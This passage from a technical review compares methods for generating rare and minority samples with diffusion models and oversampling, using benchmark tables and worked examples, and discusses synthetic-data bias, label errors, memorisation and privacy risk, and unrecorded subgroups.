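Here α is the factor by which noising has shrunk the original image at the starting step. Without skipping, α is often close to zero and the second term vanishes, so boosting has almost no effect. With α = 0.01 and γ² = 18, the variance rises by 0.17 per cent in a direction where v is 1, but becomes 2.4 times as large in a direction where v is 1,000.

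In images, the directions with the largest variance are broad features such as overall brightness. The paper's tests agree with this calculation. Removing fine detail from the boosted noise hardly affected the result, while removing the coarse components quickly reduced the benefit. A group that differs from the majority only in small details may therefore gain little.

The next table shows the effect of each change on celebrity faces. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) here compares the output only with the real images that have the most distant neighbours, so a lower score means the output is closer to rare images. Precision is the share of generated images that lie close to at least one of these rare images.

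| Variance of starting noise | FID, boost only | FID, boost and skip | Precision, boost and skip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0 | 74.4 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 81.8 | 23.6 | 0.77 |
| 9 | 82.1 | 219.2 | 0.05 |

The combination worked far better than boosting alone, but too much boosting ruined the images. Even the precision of 0.77 may be an overestimate, because rare images have distant neighbours, so the metric counts a wide area around them as close.

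Um and colleagues also compared quality, time and memory use on ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, again using rare images as the reference. Time and memory are per image on one A100 processor.

| Sampler | FID | Seconds | Memory | Extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 18.4 | 0.99 | 86 MB | None |
| Sehwag and colleagues | 11.4 | 2.75 | 187 MB | Over 16 days |
| Minority guidance | 12.5 | 2.27 | 184 MB | Over 16 days |
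| Self-guided | 11.2 | 2.80 | 387 MB | None |
| Boost-and-Skip | 12.7 | 0.98 | 86 MB | None |

Boost-and-Skip achieved about four-fifths of the best method's improvement in roughly a third of the time. At 256 by 256 pixels, its FID of 10.04 nearly matched the self-guided method's 9.98 (lower is better). On bedroom photographs it scored 44.8, which was worse than the self-guided method (36.9) and minority guidance (41.8) but better than the ordinary sampler (63.3).

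The paper also reports three density measures. The first is the average distance from a generated image to its five nearest neighbours. The second, the local outlier factor, compares the density around an image with the density around its neighbours. The third, the Rarity Score, is higher when an image falls in a sparse part of the real data. Charts show Boost-and-Skip performing about as well as the guided samplers on all three, but the paper gives no averages. High values on the first two are weak evidence of rarity by themselves, because a badly distorted image also has distant neighbours.

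### Rarity depends on the definition

*Enhanced Low-Density Region Exploration in Classifier-Guided Diffusion Models* (Singh, Verma and Ojha, 2026) simplifies the approach of Sehwag and colleagues. At each step, the method pushes the noisy image away from its class and pushes the model's estimate of the finished image back towards that class, using the same existing classifier for both.

This time they measured FID against ordinary ImageNet images, and they also measured recall. The unmodified model had a recall of 0.63 and an FID of 2.1. Each gain in coverage made the output as a whole match the data less closely. Two settings of the new method raised recall to 0.65 and 0.67 but worsened FID to 3.0 and 4.2, and the method of Sehwag and colleagues reached a recall of 0.68 with an FID of 5.7.

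*Beyond Generative Priors* tested a different definition of rarity. It used DINOv2, a network trained on 142 million images, to estimate how unusual each real photograph is, and took the most unusual ones as the reference. Its method, JEPA guidance, steers a diffusion model towards images that the same network rates as unusual.

| Sampler | FID, celebrity faces | FID, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12.1 | 26.4 |
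| Sehwag and colleagues | 61.6 | 42.3 |
| Minority guidance | 58.3 | 34.8 |
| Self-guided | 61.8 | 37.9 |
| Boost-and-Skip | 67.1 | 32.0 |
| JEPA guidance | 8.5 | 18.3 |

All four older methods did worse than ordinary sampling. JEPA guidance had an advantage because it targeted the same score used to select the reference images. The failure of the others is more informative, because it shows that a sampler can produce images that one model scores as rare while moving further from those that another model scores as rare. Neither model's score necessarily identifies a social minority. Among the 25 images that DINOv2 rated most unusual in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, 60 per cent were birds and 24 per cent were aeroplanes.

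Rare generated samples can still be useful for training. In both papers, classifiers learned to recognise 40 attributes in celebrity photographs. Their average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.746 with real images only and 0.742 with 50,000 ordinary generated images added. It rose to 0.757 when the added images were self-guided samples and 0.755 when they came from Boost-and-Skip.

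JEPA guidance reached an F1 of 0.775 with only 30,000 images, but part of its lead may come from how its F1 was calculated. Its F1 equals the harmonic mean of its average precision and recall, while every other F1 in the comparison is about 0.013 below the same mean for its own method. Calculated the same way as the others, its F1 would probably be about 0.76.

### When more synthetic data stops helping

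A common rule is to generate minority records until both classes are the same size. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Synthetic Augmentation in Imbalanced Learning*, show that this can be too many or too few. They judge a classifier by its average loss when both classes count equally. At the best possible classifier, the training data pulls the solution away by

bias = (π₀ − ½)d + π_s m

where π₀ is the majority's share of the training data and π_s is the synthetic records' share. The vector d measures how differently the two classes pull on the classifier, and m measures the pull of the generator's errors. Adding synthetic records moves π₀ towards one half, which shrinks the first term, but it enlarges the second.

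If d is zero, imbalance causes no first-order bias and synthetic records can only add errors. One example is a linear model with squared loss when the two classes have the same shape and lie at equal distances on either side of zero. Ma and Zhang simulated this case with 100 minority and 2,000 majority records. Adding more synthetic records from SMOTE or a fitted bell curve generally made the classifier worse. Only a generator that drew from the true minority distribution, which no real generator can do, kept improving it.

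In another example, the majority centres on 0, the minority on 1 and the synthetic minority on 0.5. With the same numbers of real records, equal class sizes would require 1,900 synthetic ones, and the model's coefficient would then be about 0.23 instead of the correct 0.33. Reaching 0.33 would take 7,600 synthetic records. Adding records can correct the coefficient only because the synthetic records' error happens to lie in a direction that a larger number can offset. No number of them would correct an error in an unrelated direction.

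Since a developer rarely knows d or m, Ma and Zhang recommend trying several amounts of synthetic data and keeping the one with the lowest loss on real validation data, with the classes weighted equally. In the simulations where synthetic data could not help, this procedure usually chose an amount at or near zero. But each validation set contained 2,000 minority cases, twenty times as many as the training set did. A developer with that many spare minority records would do better to train on them, and one with only a few could rely on the choice much less.

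Cherkaoui and colleagues likewise conclude that better training cannot make up for the absence of representative rare cases. They see promise in correcting a standard diffusion model during sampling when no more data is available, but call the method's effectiveness unproven.

### Invented combinations and wrong labels

Interpolation can create cases that do not exist. If two minority patients have different forms of a disease, SMOTE may produce a patient halfway between them, with a combination of test results that neither form causes. Steering a diffusion model can have a similar effect. Singh and colleagues guided a model towards the class "electric guitar" while it generated a butterfly, and obtained images with features of both. They blended the classes deliberately, but their method for generating rare samples also pushes an image towards all the other classes at once, so an unusual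 butterfly it produces may look slightly less like a butterfly.

When SMOTE creates a record by interpolating between two minority patients, the minority label may not fit it. Suppose minority patients have test values near −3 and 3, while majority patients cluster around 0. A record halfway between a patient at −3 and one at 3 would be labelled minority, although nearly every real patient with that value belongs to the majority. SMOTE makes this less likely by pairing each patient with a close neighbour, but in a very small group even the nearest neighbour may be far away.

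In the experiments on celebrity photographs, an existing classifier labelled the generated images. This avoids relying on each image's intended label, but classifiers tend to be least reliable on unusual images. The improvement in F1 suggests that most labels were accurate enough to be useful, though an average over 40 attributes could hide serious errors in a few.

### Memorising the few real members

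Oversampling trains a model on the same few people's records repeatedly. When CTGAN selects the hospital's group column, each minority record is about 13 times as likely to appear as each majority record. With weights that equalise the groups, each minority record counts 19 times as much as a majority record. The model may then reproduce the minority records instead of learning what they have in common.

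Chen and colleagues saw signs of this in images. A standard diffusion model's output for a rare class clustered around the few training images of that class. They also warn that repeatedly resampling a rare class makes overfitting worse. IMLE-GAN may carry a similar risk, because it explicitly moves generated images towards individual real ones.

Memorisation exposes people to membership inference, an attack that tries to determine whether a particular person's record was in the training data. One simple version checks whether any generated record is unusually close to that person's. If the dataset covers patients at an HIV clinic, a successful attack reveals a diagnosis. SMOTE offers little protection because it places each new record at a random point on the line between two real ones. One in ten therefore lies within 5 per cent of the line's length from a real record. Generated images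 that cluster around training images are a warning sign, but they don't show how often an attack would succeed. Measuring that requires trying the attack on records known to be in the training data and others known not to be, with a separate test for the small group.

Differential privacy limits such attacks, but reweighting increases the noise it requires. If a minority record counts ten times, adding or removing one person can change a weighted count by 10 instead of 1. The same privacy guarantee then needs ten times as much noise, and noise already affects small groups most.

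### Groups that nobody recorded

A method that uses group labels treats everyone with the same label alike, so it cannot detect or correct the loss of an unlabelled group within them, and it can even cause that loss. Suppose a dataset contains 6,000 men and 4,000 women, and 300 of the men and 20 of the women belong to a linguistic minority not recorded in the data. A generator that perfectly equalised men and women, and otherwise copied the data, would produce 5,000 of each. The linguistic minority would fall from 320 people to 275 without any error in the balancing.

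Methods without group labels avoid this problem. Schreurs and colleagues train more often on examples that have few close neighbors in feature space. The general version of IMLE-GAN trains the generator to produce a sample close to every real example, and the sampling methods target low-density regions wherever they occur. But these methods help an unrecorded group only if its members look unusual in the features the method uses. Members of the linguistic minority, for example, might have ordinary medical records apart from a few missed appointments.

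A small reference set can help if it is a random sample of the whole population, because it should then include unrecorded groups in roughly their real proportions. Balancing the reference set only by sex does not ensure this. Even with a random sample, the classifier that sets the weights has to detect the difference in proportions, and 200 reference records would contain only about six members of a group that makes up 3 per cent of the population. Confirming that the method had worked for that group would also require identifying its members.
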